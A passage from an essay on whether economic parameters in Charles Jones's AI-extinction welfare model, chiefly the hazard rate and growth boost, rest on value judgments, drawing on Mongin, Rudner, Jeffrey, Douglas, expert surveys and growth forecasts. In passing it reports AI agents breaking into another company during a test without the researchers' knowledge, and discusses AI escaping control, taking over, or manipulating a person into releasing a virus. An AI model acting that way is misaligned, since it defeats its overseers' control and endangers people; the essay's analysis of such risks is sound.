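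Mongin finds another difficulty in Weber's claim that a scholar can study a trade unionist's values without taking a position on them. Weber had in mind a typical trade unionist, not a particular person, so the scholar has to make the values consistent and fill in what is missing. He can use logic to find that two of the values conflict, but not to decide which one to drop, and Mongin suspects that scholars tend to keep the values they hold themselves. An economist who bases a poverty line on what poor people regard as necessities could face the same choice if their answers conflict.

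Mongin does not extend this suspicion to the simplified people economists invent to make a point, such as an investor with a given aversion to risk. The economist stipulates what such a person wants, and nobody takes this for a complete account of anyone's values. Jones's planner is one of these invented people as long as he is only an example.

### A test in two stages

Economists usually call a statement normative if the economist who makes it is making a value judgment, and positive otherwise. According to Mongin, she makes a value judgment only if she sincerely asserts a statement that contains an evaluative predicate, an expression such as "good" or "just" that she uses to evaluate what she is talking about.

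An actor who plays Hamlet speaks Hamlet's lines but asserts nothing. Mongin holds that a value judgment requires sincerity as well as assertion. The head of a central bank, for example, might publicly call a slower recovery bad just to convince markets that he will not raise interest rates. He would then be asserting an evaluative statement without making the corresponding value judgment.

The test does not apply to statements that are true by definition. If an economist defines "poverty" as an income below $5 a day, the $5 statement only repeats her definition.

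If "poverty" has its ordinary sense, the first question is whether "living in a state of poverty" is an evaluative predicate. Mongin thinks it is. He considers "poverty" a thick concept because it describes a person's circumstances and also presents them as undesirable. He admits that he has no general criterion for recognising evaluative predicates and that philosophers haven't found one either. He relies instead on signs, for example that such predicates come in degrees, refer to some yardstick, and are connected with action. "Poverty" shows these signs, but they don't prove much, because "hot" also shows them when used in a kitchen.

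Mongin's better evidence is an imagined dispute. One development economist says that people who have enough to eat and can get basic schooling and medical care are not poor. Another says that they are still poor if they can afford nothing more. The two could agree on what these people eat and how far away the clinic is, but they disagree about whether to call them poor, because only one of the economists considers this way of living acceptable. Mongin concludes that they will not settle the dispute without discussing that evaluation.

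The economists would still disagree if they replaced "poverty" with two terms, "basic poverty" and "broad poverty". Mongin argues that the word is not ambiguous, because it describes and evaluates at the same time, whereas an ambiguous word has one meaning or the other. The new terms would help readers see what each economist had counted. But if the government had promised free school meals to children in poverty, it would still have to decide which children to feed, and the economists would have to go back to their original argument.

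The answer to Mongin's other question depends on whether the speaker is reporting someone else's standard or applying her own. A statistician who writes that the ministry counts people with less than $5 a day as poor makes a judgment of fact, even if she thinks the line is far too low. If she sincerely writes in her own name that people with less than $5 a day are living in poverty, she makes both a judgment of fact and a value judgment. The usual rule then classifies her statement as both positive and normative, although it was supposed to prevent that overlap.

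The economists in the imagined sample may disagree because they don't know whether the speaker has defined the word, is quoting a ministry or means what she says, and each can fill in the missing context differently.

Suppose the statistician adds that she agrees with the ministry's line. Mongin discusses a similar case, in which an economist reports that Muslims in East London think it despicable to eat pork, and that this affects how much pork people buy there. The economist then mentions that he disapproves of eating pork himself. This is a value judgment, but it would be strange to say that it makes his finding about pork sales normative. Likewise, the statistician's agreement with the ministry does not change how many people she finds below the line. To find out whether a number depends on a value judgment, we have to look at how its author arrived at the number and what she did with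 it, not just whether she has made such a judgment.

### Three questions for any parameter

Mongin's test applies to statements, and a parameter is only a number. But a value judgment can come in when someone defines the parameter, estimates it or puts it into a formula, so we can ask about each of these three steps for any parameter in a welfare model.

*Does its definition use an evaluative concept?* Defining the share of people living in poverty requires one, but defining the share living on less than $5 a day does not, once economists have agreed how to measure income. The imaginary technician with no view about what is good can calculate the share below $5 by herself, but she needs somebody else's standard to calculate the share in poverty.

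Suppose a survey has reached only a few villages, and the share of people below the $5 poverty line could be anything from 20% to 40%. The government will send food for whatever share the technician reports. If she reports 20% and the truth is 40%, half of the people below the line get nothing. If she reports 40% and the truth is 20%, half of the food goes to people above it. When evidence is this thin, she may be unable to choose a figure without judging which mistake is worse. Among the parameters, this matters most for the hazard rate, because the evidence for it is thinnest.

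*Does a factual number take on an ethical role from its place in a formula?* Suppose a government judges its ministries by the share of people living on less than $5 a day, which anyone can check. A ministry that raises someone's income from $1 to $4 a day gets no credit, while one that raises someone's income from $4.90 to $5.10 does. A ministry with little money would get the best score by helping the people just below the line and ignoring the poorest. A policy that left one person on $3 a day and another on $30 would get the same score as one that left them on $4 and $12.

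## The hazard rate

The hazard rate δ in Jones's model is the yearly probability that the use of advanced AI ends humanity. Of all the model's parameters, it looks most like a plain fact. A statistician needs a view of what counts as a decent life to say how many people are poor, but she does not seem to need one to say how likely it is that everybody will die.

### The case for a plain fact

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superhuman AI, defines extinction as "literally everyone on the planet dying, like the last human drawing the last breath" (Scripps News, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, 2026). An observer could establish whether this had happened without judging whether it was bad.

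The probability is harder to define than the event. There are no past cases to count, so δ has to be a reasonable degree of belief, meaning the confidence that the evidence supports. That also looks independent of ethics. If an analyst raises his estimate from 1% to 3% because he hopes that AI will wipe us out, he has made a mistake, and anyone can see that, whatever they think of humanity.

The defender of the technical view can add that Jones's formula already accounts for values through the score he gives extinction. Someone who rejects that score, whether because everyone dies together or because AI systems might live on, can change it without changing δ.

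### How much depends on it

By Jones's rule, society should switch on the AI only if g/δ is above 6, the present value of a year of life. If g is 10%, δ has to be below about 1.67%. Jones gives results for δ values of 1% and 2%, one on each side of the cut-off. He admits that both values are "completely made up" and writes that our range of uncertainty surely includes both.

| Hazard rate δ | g/δ | Years of AI use (γ = 1) | Risk of extinction (γ = 1) | Years of AI use (γ = 2) | Risk of extinction (γ = 2) |
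|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 10 | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 2% | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The cut-off is the same for both values of γ because a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption in each case. The curvature of utility affects only how long the AI runs once society has switched it on. At a hazard rate of 0.5%, a planner with log utility would run it for 140 years, by which time consumption would have grown 1.2 million-fold, an implausible forecast. The planner would also accept a larger total risk than at 1%, because she would use the safer AI for much longer.

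A yearly rate of 1.67% adds up to about 15% over ten years, and some recent public estimates are close to that. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research led to modern AI, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He also said nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

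If dangerous AI runs for the whole decade, a 10% risk corresponds to a hazard rate of 1.05%, and the planner with log utility would use the AI for 35 years. If it arrives halfway through, the same 10% is spread over five years, so the hazard rate is 2.1% and the planner would never switch the AI on. So two people who accept Hinton's figure could still disagree about what to do because they expect the technology to arrive at different times.

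### Extinction and lost potential

The argument that δ is a plain fact works only if the event is extinction, and people who write about the dangers of AI often mean more than extinction. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare welfare under different AI futures. They note that p(doom), a popular shorthand for the chance of disaster, typically refers to human extinction within this century. But they follow the philosopher Toby Ord in defining existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Their definition includes futures in which people survive but remain for ever in a "drastically inferior" state.

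Whether humanity has lost its potential depends on what would have been worth achieving. Suppose two analysts agree that each year of AI use brings a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 0.8% chance that AI systems take over for good and look after people much as people look after their pets. One analyst thinks humanity would have lost its potential if it could no longer govern itself, so she reports an existential hazard of 1.8%. The other thinks comfortable lives are what matter, and reports 1%. With log utility, it is optimal never to use the AI at the first rate and to use it for forty years at the second, even though the analysts agree on the facts.

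Loss of control is easy to confuse with extinction, though people might survive it. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, is about extinction, but the article reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses Ord's definition of existential risk and treats such risks as one kind of catastrophic risk. His examples of catastrophe are several million deaths and severe disruption of the global order. Deaths are easier to classify than disruption because they can be counted.

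*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the role of values explicit. It compares how well things go when people deploy an AI agent with how well they go in two other cases. In one, nobody deploys the agent. In the other, events unfold without regard to what people want, which is roughly a world without the improvements people have made. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves its owner slightly worse off than if she had never switched it on, but this is not a catastrophe. An outcome is more catastrophic the closer it comes to undoing everything people have built up. The imaginary technician with no view of what is good could do this calculation, but only after somebody had told her what people want.

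She can avoid the word "potential" by reporting the two hazards separately, 1% for extinction and 0.8% for a comfortable life under AI rule. A minister would then have to decide how bad the second outcome is. If the minister thinks such a life is worth half as much as a free one, a year of AI use is about as bad as a 1.4% hazard of extinction, and she would switch the AI on.

Jones's formula has only one δ, however, and it gives a score of zero to every outcome δ covers. An economist who sets δ to 1.8% therefore treats people who live comfortably under AI rule as though they were dead. He may not notice this judgment, because he took the 1.8% from somebody else's forecast. Using a forecast of extinction only would avoid the problem but leave out a risk that many people care about.

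### How sure is sure enough?

Even an analyst who counts only extinction has to get from the evidence to a number. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that ethics enters at this step, and philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. He wanted an argument that would apply even to a perfect scientist, so he did not rely on the familiar points that scientists' values guide their choice of topic and that scientists have prejudices.

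Rudner reasoned that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, and that no evidence makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know how sure the Manhattan Project scientists were, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought this was sure enough.

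Jones's two made-up values illustrate Rudner's point. Suppose an analyst has to tell a planner with log utility either that δ is 1% or that it is 2%. If she says 1% and the truth is 2%, the planner will run the AI for forty years with a 55% chance of extinction, and expected utility will be about 4.5 instead of the 6 from never using the AI. If she says 2% and the truth is 1%, the planner will never use the AI and will get 6 instead of 6.7. The first mistake lowers expected utility by 1.5 and the second by 0.7, so the analyst should say 1% only if she is at least 68% sure of it. To calculate this threshold, she has to know how much a life is worth compared with extra consumption.

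### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey agreed that anyone who accepts hypotheses has to make value judgments, but he concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he imagined that scientists had tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and found no live virus in it. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be strong enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so either accepting or rejecting the hypothesis that the batch is safe could be wrong for one of the two. Using the strictest standard for both would be too strict for the monkeys. Jeffrey thought scientists should give the doctor and the vet the probability that the vaccine is safe and let them decide.

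The analyst in the example could do the same by telling the planner that she is 60% confident that δ is 1% and 40% confident that it is 2%. The planner could then weigh the two possibilities using her own values.

This reply suits Jones's model especially well, because his formula already multiplies δ by the value of a life. Suppose the analyst's honest estimate is 1.2%, but she reports 2% to be on the safe side. The formula then counts the harm of extinction twice, in δ and in the value of a life. A planner who would have run the AI for 23 years at 1.2% never switches it on at 2%, and she cannot tell that the analyst made this decision for her.

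Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 1.2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1.2%, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. In his example, a man bets that the ice on a lake is thick enough to skate on. If the longest odds the man will offer are four to one, he shows that he is about 80% confident, without having to accept any theory about his own confidence.

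But Jeffrey listed Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view. His view also requires a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and he noted that physics books state the laws of electromagnetism without assigning them probabilities. He conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to his view but did not think they could save Rudner's.

Jeffrey seems right about the vaccine, where tests can narrow the probability enough for the doctor and the vet to use it. It is less clear that the analyst has one definite degree of belief about δ. If Hinton is right that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of extinction, she may feel equally comfortable with 1% and 2%, so asking her for a single number is asking her to choose. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics have found real faults in Rudner's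 argument, but tries to repair it by considering the form in which scientists must report their results to policymakers. The form matters here because Jones's formula takes one number, and an analyst who is unsure between 1% and 2% loses something when she reduces her opinion to a single number.

### Before there is a probability

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argued that Jeffrey's advice comes too late, because scientists have already taken risks by the time they have a probability to report. The main example in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without any dioxin, so researchers have to decide how much more cancer the exposed animals must have before they attribute the difference to dioxin. A strict standard makes them less likely to mistake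 a harmless dose for a harmful one, but more likely to miss a harmful one. In a given experiment they can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

Douglas finds the same kind of choice when researchers decide which method to trust, how to classify a doubtful observation, and which background assumptions to use. A regulator who receives only the final estimate cannot see these choices, so she cannot remake them according to her own values. Douglas also thinks that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes, particularly because the public treats what they say as authoritative.

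She agrees with the philosopher Carl Hempel, who introduced the term "inductive risk", that a value judgment is never evidence for or against a hypothesis. Wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to think that it is. But if a false alarm would do serious harm, that may be a reason to ask for more evidence before calling dioxin dangerous.

### Building a hazard rate

Douglas's argument is most relevant if analysts build δ out of many smaller judgments, as some now hope to do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts and traces the method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Engineers divided a disaster into a sequence of smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined the estimates. A newer method, the Bayesian network, also combines smaller probabilities, using a diagram of how each event affects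 the chances of others, and analysts can update it when new evidence arrives.

For example, an analyst might think that in any year there is a 10% chance that an AI system tries to escape human control, a 40% chance that it succeeds if it tries, and a 30% chance that everyone dies if it succeeds. Multiplying these gives a hazard rate of 1.2%. She needs evidence for the first figure. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The researchers running the test had not known about it, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The Los Angeles Times reports that 700 AI agents were involved and that they did it to solve a problem.

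The analyst could classify this incident as an attempt to escape control, or as a badly contained test in which the agents pursued the goal they had. If she counts it as an attempt and raises her first figure to 15%, the hazard rate becomes 1.8%, and the planner with log utility, who would otherwise use the AI for 23 years, never uses it. The incident is an example of Douglas's doubtful observation. If she wrongly counts it, people may give up a great deal of growth, and if she wrongly dismisses it, they may run a risk they would have refused.

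She can often answer Douglas as Jeffrey answered Rudner. She can say how likely she thinks it is that the agents were trying to escape control, instead of classifying the incident, and adjust the first figure accordingly. This solves the problem for every doubtful observation she notices. But a large model contains hundreds of such choices, including where she looked for incidents and when she stopped looking, and nobody will write all of them down.

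The reactor study assumed that engineers could list in advance the ways a plant might fail. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption suits AI poorly, because people use the same system for many purposes in settings its designers cannot foresee. They also note that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated figures for Bayesian networks. The European Union's code of practice for developers of the most advanced AI models requires "state of the art" methods, but according to Jackson and colleagues, there is no agreement on what these are. One method they describe gives a band of risk instead of a single probability. That is more honest, but a band from 1% to 2% would not be enough for Jones's planner to decide whether to switch the AI on.

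Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the greatest difficulty is that no one has imagined many of the possible disasters. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios of AI disasters and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The idea comes partly from the American terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Repeating the exercise would gradually lengthen the list of disasters considered. They expect it to calm exaggerated fears as well, because a detailed story makes it easier to see when a disaster is implausible.

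An analyst who adds up the probabilities of the listed scenarios gives all the others a probability of zero, which is surely too low. If she adds 0.3% for scenarios nobody has thought of, she has hardly any evidence for that figure. The lack of evidence doesn't make the figure a moral judgment, because people can be bold or cautious in guessing about things that have no moral importance, such as the number of undiscovered beetle species. The figure becomes a moral judgment if she chooses 0.3% instead of 0.1% because extinction would be so terrible. A reader who sees only the final hazard rate cannot tell whether she did this.

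### Asking the experts

The usual alternative is to ask AI experts. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses to take the fourth round of a survey it has run since 2016. All had published in 2023 at one of six leading conferences and journals. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 2,052 replied, about 10%, and the organisers analysed 1,580 replies after removing people invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

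The average answer to the general question about the worst outcomes was 18.3%, and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of the researchers answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%. The organisers warned that the sample does not represent the whole field and probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

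The general question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Each researcher therefore had to decide which losses of power are as severe as extinction, as the two analysts did when they disagreed about life under AI rule. An economist who puts the answers into δ adopts about 1,500 such decisions without being able to see any of them.

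He also has to supply a time period, because the question did not mention one. If the 18.3% refers to ten years of AI use, the hazard rate is 2.0%, which is above the cut-off. If it refers to fifty years, the rate is 0.4%, and with log utility the AI would run for 187 years. Assuming ten years, using the median instead of the average lowers the rate from 2.0% to about 1.05%. Whether he should use the average or the median depends on what he thinks the researchers' disagreement shows, but he could easily choose the one that gives the policy he prefers.

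Answers to such surveys can depend heavily on the wording of the question. The researchers thought there was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the organisers asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. The organisers could not fully explain the 56-year gap between the answers to these similar-sounding questions. It would be surprising if the same people's answers about extinction were reliable to within a percentage point a year, which is the difference between Jones's two values.

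### What the forecasters disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI and had them look for the source of their disagreement. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group consisted of experts in the subject, and the sceptics were mostly forecasters with outstanding records on other questions. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%.

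The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

People can disagree for a long time about a fact that nobody can check yet. Robbins might still have taken this for a disagreement about ends, since neither argument nor any expected evidence was likely to resolve it. But the project's other main result suggests that the two groups did not differ much in their values. For the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including large falls in population and widespread misery, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Both groups seem to have thought that AI could eventually go very badly, but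 they differed much more over whether it would cause an existential catastrophe this century.

Recent public arguments are also mostly about facts. In Scripps News, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that every step in making a virus has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions, so the attempt would probably fail. They disagree about biology, and people with opposite moral views could take the same side.

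Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a different objection in the same article. She says scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and that people should be able to prove or disprove them. This concerns how much evidence someone needs before asserting something, which was Rudner's subject. Someone could agree with her that nobody has shown that AI will kill everyone and still think there is a 2% chance that it will.

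One way to find out whether a forecaster's values have affected her estimate is to ask whether she would give the same number in a small private bet. If she would say 1% in the bet but 5% to a government, the consequences of a mistake have influenced what she tells the government. If she would give the same figure in both cases, her disagreement with other forecasters is probably about the facts, however strongly they all feel about it.

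Nobody has to be able to collect on the bet. But the test detects only values that affect the final answer, so it would not show that she had learned most of what she knows from researchers who had decided, in Douglas's sense, what to count as a warning sign.

### Whose conduct to hold fixed

Even if analysts agreed to count only extinction and agreed on all the evidence, they could not give Jones's planner a single hazard rate unless they were told what people would do about safety. Jones treats δ as a constant, but he mentions earlier work by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which the risk grows with total consumption and falls as society spends more on protecting itself.

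For instance, the hazard rate might be 2.5% if companies race each other without restrictions, 1.5% under present rules, and 0.5% if governments allow only systems that have passed strict tests. With log utility, the planner would never use the AI in the first case, but would use it for about seven years in the second and 140 years in the third. All three rates can be correct at once, because each assumes a different policy.

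The analyst could try to stay neutral by assuming whatever conduct she thinks most likely. What is most likely is a factual question, but her answer might change what people do. If she predicts that governments will be careless and publishes a rate of 2.5%, they may become careful. Expectations also change quickly. The survey's respondents answered in December 2024 without being told how much safety effort to assume. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development and for independent evaluators to examine AI models, according to Insider.gr. A researcher who had assumed in 2024 that companies would never accept this might now give a lower figure, even if she had learned nothing new about the technology.

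It is also odd to give Jones's planner a hazard rate based on how companies are most likely to behave. She can shut down advanced AI everywhere after forty years, so she can presumably also make companies test it. If her adviser tells her that the hazard rate is 2.5% because companies are careless, she may give up AI when she could have made it safer. If he tells her it is 0.5% because that would be the rate under strict rules, and she then fails to impose them, she will run a far greater risk than she thinks. He can avoid both mistakes by giving her all three rates and explaining what each one assumes. If he gives her only one, he decides for her which parts of other people's behaviour she must accept.

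Companies face this choice too. Suppose five of them together bring 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction. If any one of them stopped, the other four would take over most of its work, so growth would fall only to 9% and the risk to 1.9%. Together, the five have a growth-to-risk ratio of 5, below the 6 that Jones's rule requires, so under that rule they should all stop. But each company's own contribution is 1% growth and 0.1% risk, a ratio of 10, so each can conclude that it should carry on.

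Each of the five companies has taken what the other four do as given, and none has made a mistake in its arithmetic or its forecast. Taking the others' behaviour as given is reasonable if a company has no influence over them, but much less so if the companies could agree to stop together, or if a government is asking the question. An analyst can estimate both ratios without having a moral opinion, but she cannot say which of them is "the" ratio until somebody decides whether the companies may treat one another's behaviour as an excuse.

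## The growth boost

Jones's planner accepts the hazard rate in return for the growth boost g, which Jones sets at 10% a year. To improve on that figure, an economist would have to forecast the growth of measured output, which is difficult, though economists make such forecasts every year. Because the formula weighs g against the loss of people's lives, she would also have to work out how much better off that growth would make them, which she could not learn from even a perfect forecast of output.

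### How fast will output grow?

If the hazard rate is 1% and a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the planner should switch the AI on only if g is above 6%. Some recent forecasts of g are above 6% and others are below it.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with outstanding records and members of the public. The median forecast in every group was that American GDP, the economy's total output, would grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium run. The survey also described a scenario in which, by 2030, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists thought growth in that scenario would reach 3.5% by 2050. They gave the scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting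 Research Institute's shorter account of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

Others expect far more. Growiec and Prettner think that once machines can do all the work, output could grow about as fast as computing hardware, at 20–30% a year. Bayesian Investor, in the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), forecasts that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. With log utility, Jones's planner would never use the AI at 3.5% growth, but at 20% she would run it for 70 years and accept an even chance of extinction.

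Earlier estimates were just as far apart. In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that growth could become explosive if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points a year.

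Much of the gap between such estimates comes from a few inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%) by labour's share of costs (57%) and by the gain in workers' productivity on those tasks. Acemoglu had put that gain at 27%, based on early studies of call centres and writing. *Scaling Laws* uses 175%, extrapolated from its own experiments on the assumption that AI models keep improving, and arrives at a 20% rise in productivity over ten years. With 27%, the same multiplication gives 3%. Acemoglu's own total was below 1% because he thought most of the affected tasks were either of little value or ones AI could not yet do reliably.

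Growth also depends on the tasks that AI can't do. A builder who gets free bricks still has to wait for the electrician. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links, and measure their importance by the elasticity of substitution σ, which is higher the more easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of another. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs, output would be multiplied by

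(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti suppose that cognitive work that AI could take over makes up a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, infinite productivity in all of that work would raise output by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.5 it would raise output by half, and with σ at 0.75 output would more than triple.

AI could remove the weak links faster if it also did research, because new ideas would improve the machines, and better machines would take over more tasks, including research. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if machines keep improving at their past rate in American businesses. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate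 how many tasks firms automated each year, a step they call "heroic".

Weak links may affect the hazard rate too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that they delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because someone who wants to do harm only has to damage one link, for example by hacking the financial system.

These disagreements are largely technical. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the gap between the two camps mostly to how seriously they take bottlenecks. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Someone who wants a quieter world and someone who wants riches could agree on the value of σ. Growth forecasts are also much easier to check than forecasts of extinction. If the economy grows by 3% in 2040,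 people will be able to see that Bayesian Investor was wrong.

People's values do affect growth, since some tasks need people only because we want people to do them. Jones and Tonetti mention running a kindergarten classroom, and Jones (2025) adds music and sport in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. But an economist can predict that parents will keep wanting human teachers without having a view about whether they should.

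She does have to leave out growth that would happen without AI. Consumption in Jones's simple model stays constant unless the AI runs, so if she entered 3.5%, she would credit AI with the roughly 2% that would probably have come anyway.

### How statisticians add up consumption

Real consumption is consumption after correction for inflation. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the formula for its growth:

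g = s₁·g₁ + s₂·g₂ + …

where g₁ is the growth in the quantity of the first good and s₁ is that good's share of total spending. If people spend 80% of their money on food, which grows by 1%, and 20% on software, which grows by 10%, real consumption grows by 2.8%. Prices matter because they help to determine the shares.

Trammell shows that this figure tracks well-being if everybody has the same tastes and divides a budget in the same proportions whatever its size. But a starving person spends a much larger share of their budget on basic food than a billionaire does.

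In Trammell's example, people at first consume only food, and its quantity grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. As extra food becomes less useful to them, people spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%. They are better off, since they have music as well as all the food they would have had otherwise. But measured output ends up lower than it would have been without the quartet.

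New goods matter especially for Jones's cautious results. When γ is 2, utility is 6 today and has a ceiling of 7, so a planner who would otherwise keep today's standard of living forever would accept at most a 14% risk of extinction in return for infinite consumption. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, suggest that new and better goods raise the ceiling. If AI's inventions raised it to 10, the planner would accept a 40% risk in return for unlimited quantities of them. She cannot tell from a forecast of g which ceiling applies.

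Jones, who based the AI model on consumption growth, now thinks that GDP growth can be "a profoundly misleading welfare statistic". He and Trammell propose to infer gains in well-being from changes in what people pay to reduce their risk of death. On this measure, lifetime utility in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas the usual method implies that it roughly doubled. But they also report that if the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half, so their method is not yet a reliable substitute for the usual one.

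Real consumption leaves out some things that raise no moral difficulty. It counts a meal cooked by a restaurant but not one cooked by a family, and it hardly counts free software. Economists can ask people how much money they would accept to give up a free program for a month, and add that amount to consumption.

Time away from work is harder to value. Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* describes a measure by Jones and Peter Klenow that includes leisure as well as consumption. In the survey's scenario of rapid progress, economists expected the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. A measure that counts every hour away from work as leisure would record a gain, but some of these people would have lost jobs they valued. Jones says in his slides that working less as we get richer is a good thing, but also that some work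 is good and meaningful. To reflect both remarks in one number, an economist has to judge what work is worth to people and whether it matters that they did not choose to stop.

### Whose growth?

The spending shares also determine whose growth counts. Anton Korinek has modelled an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless the government redistributes income.

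Suppose, purely for illustration, that the richest tenth of the population has half of all consumption, and that AI raises its consumption by 18% a year and everyone else's by 2%. Weighted by spending, growth is half of 18% plus half of 2%, or 10%, which is Jones's figure. Weighted by person, it is a tenth of 18% plus nine tenths of 2%, or 3.6%.

Under log utility, a 1% rise in consumption adds the same amount of utility whether the person is rich or poor. A planner who adds up people's utilities therefore has to use the average of their individual growth rates. With δ at 1% and an average value of life of 6, Jones's planner would run the AI for forty years if that average were 10% and would never switch it on if it were 3.6%.

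The two groups would also disagree about whether to gamble on AI. On Jones's formula, a year of life is worth about 8 years of their own consumption to people in the richest tenth and 5.8 to everyone else. The rich gain 18% for an expected loss of 8%, and the others gain 2% for an expected loss of 5.8%. Jones writes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to take the gamble because extra consumption does more for them, but this assumes that they receive the extra consumption.

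The gap between the two growth figures widens over time. After ten years the richest tenth would have 81% of all consumption, so growth weighted by spending would rise to about 15%, while growth weighted by person would still be 3.6%. If the government taxed the gains and shared them out so that everyone's consumption grew by 10%, both figures would be 10%. So the forecaster has to know what policy to assume, as with the hazard rate.

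In a 1976 paper on real national income, Sen proposed treating the same good in two people's hands as two different goods, each with its own weight. A loaf costs a hungry person and a well-fed one the same, so more price data would not show which weights to use. Robbins had said that no observation could compare the satisfaction the two get from it. An economist who weights growth by spending still makes this comparison, because she counts an extra pound's worth of bread equally whoever eats it.

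Sen suggested weights that depend on a person's rank, with the poorest counting most. His measure then equals average income multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality. In the illustration, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.40 to about 0.44 after one year, so the measure grows by 3.3%. This is close to the person-weighted figure, but Sen chose his weights because he thought a person's place in the distribution should matter. Other economists could choose different weights, for example through γ, which also measures aversion to inequality.

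### Longer lives

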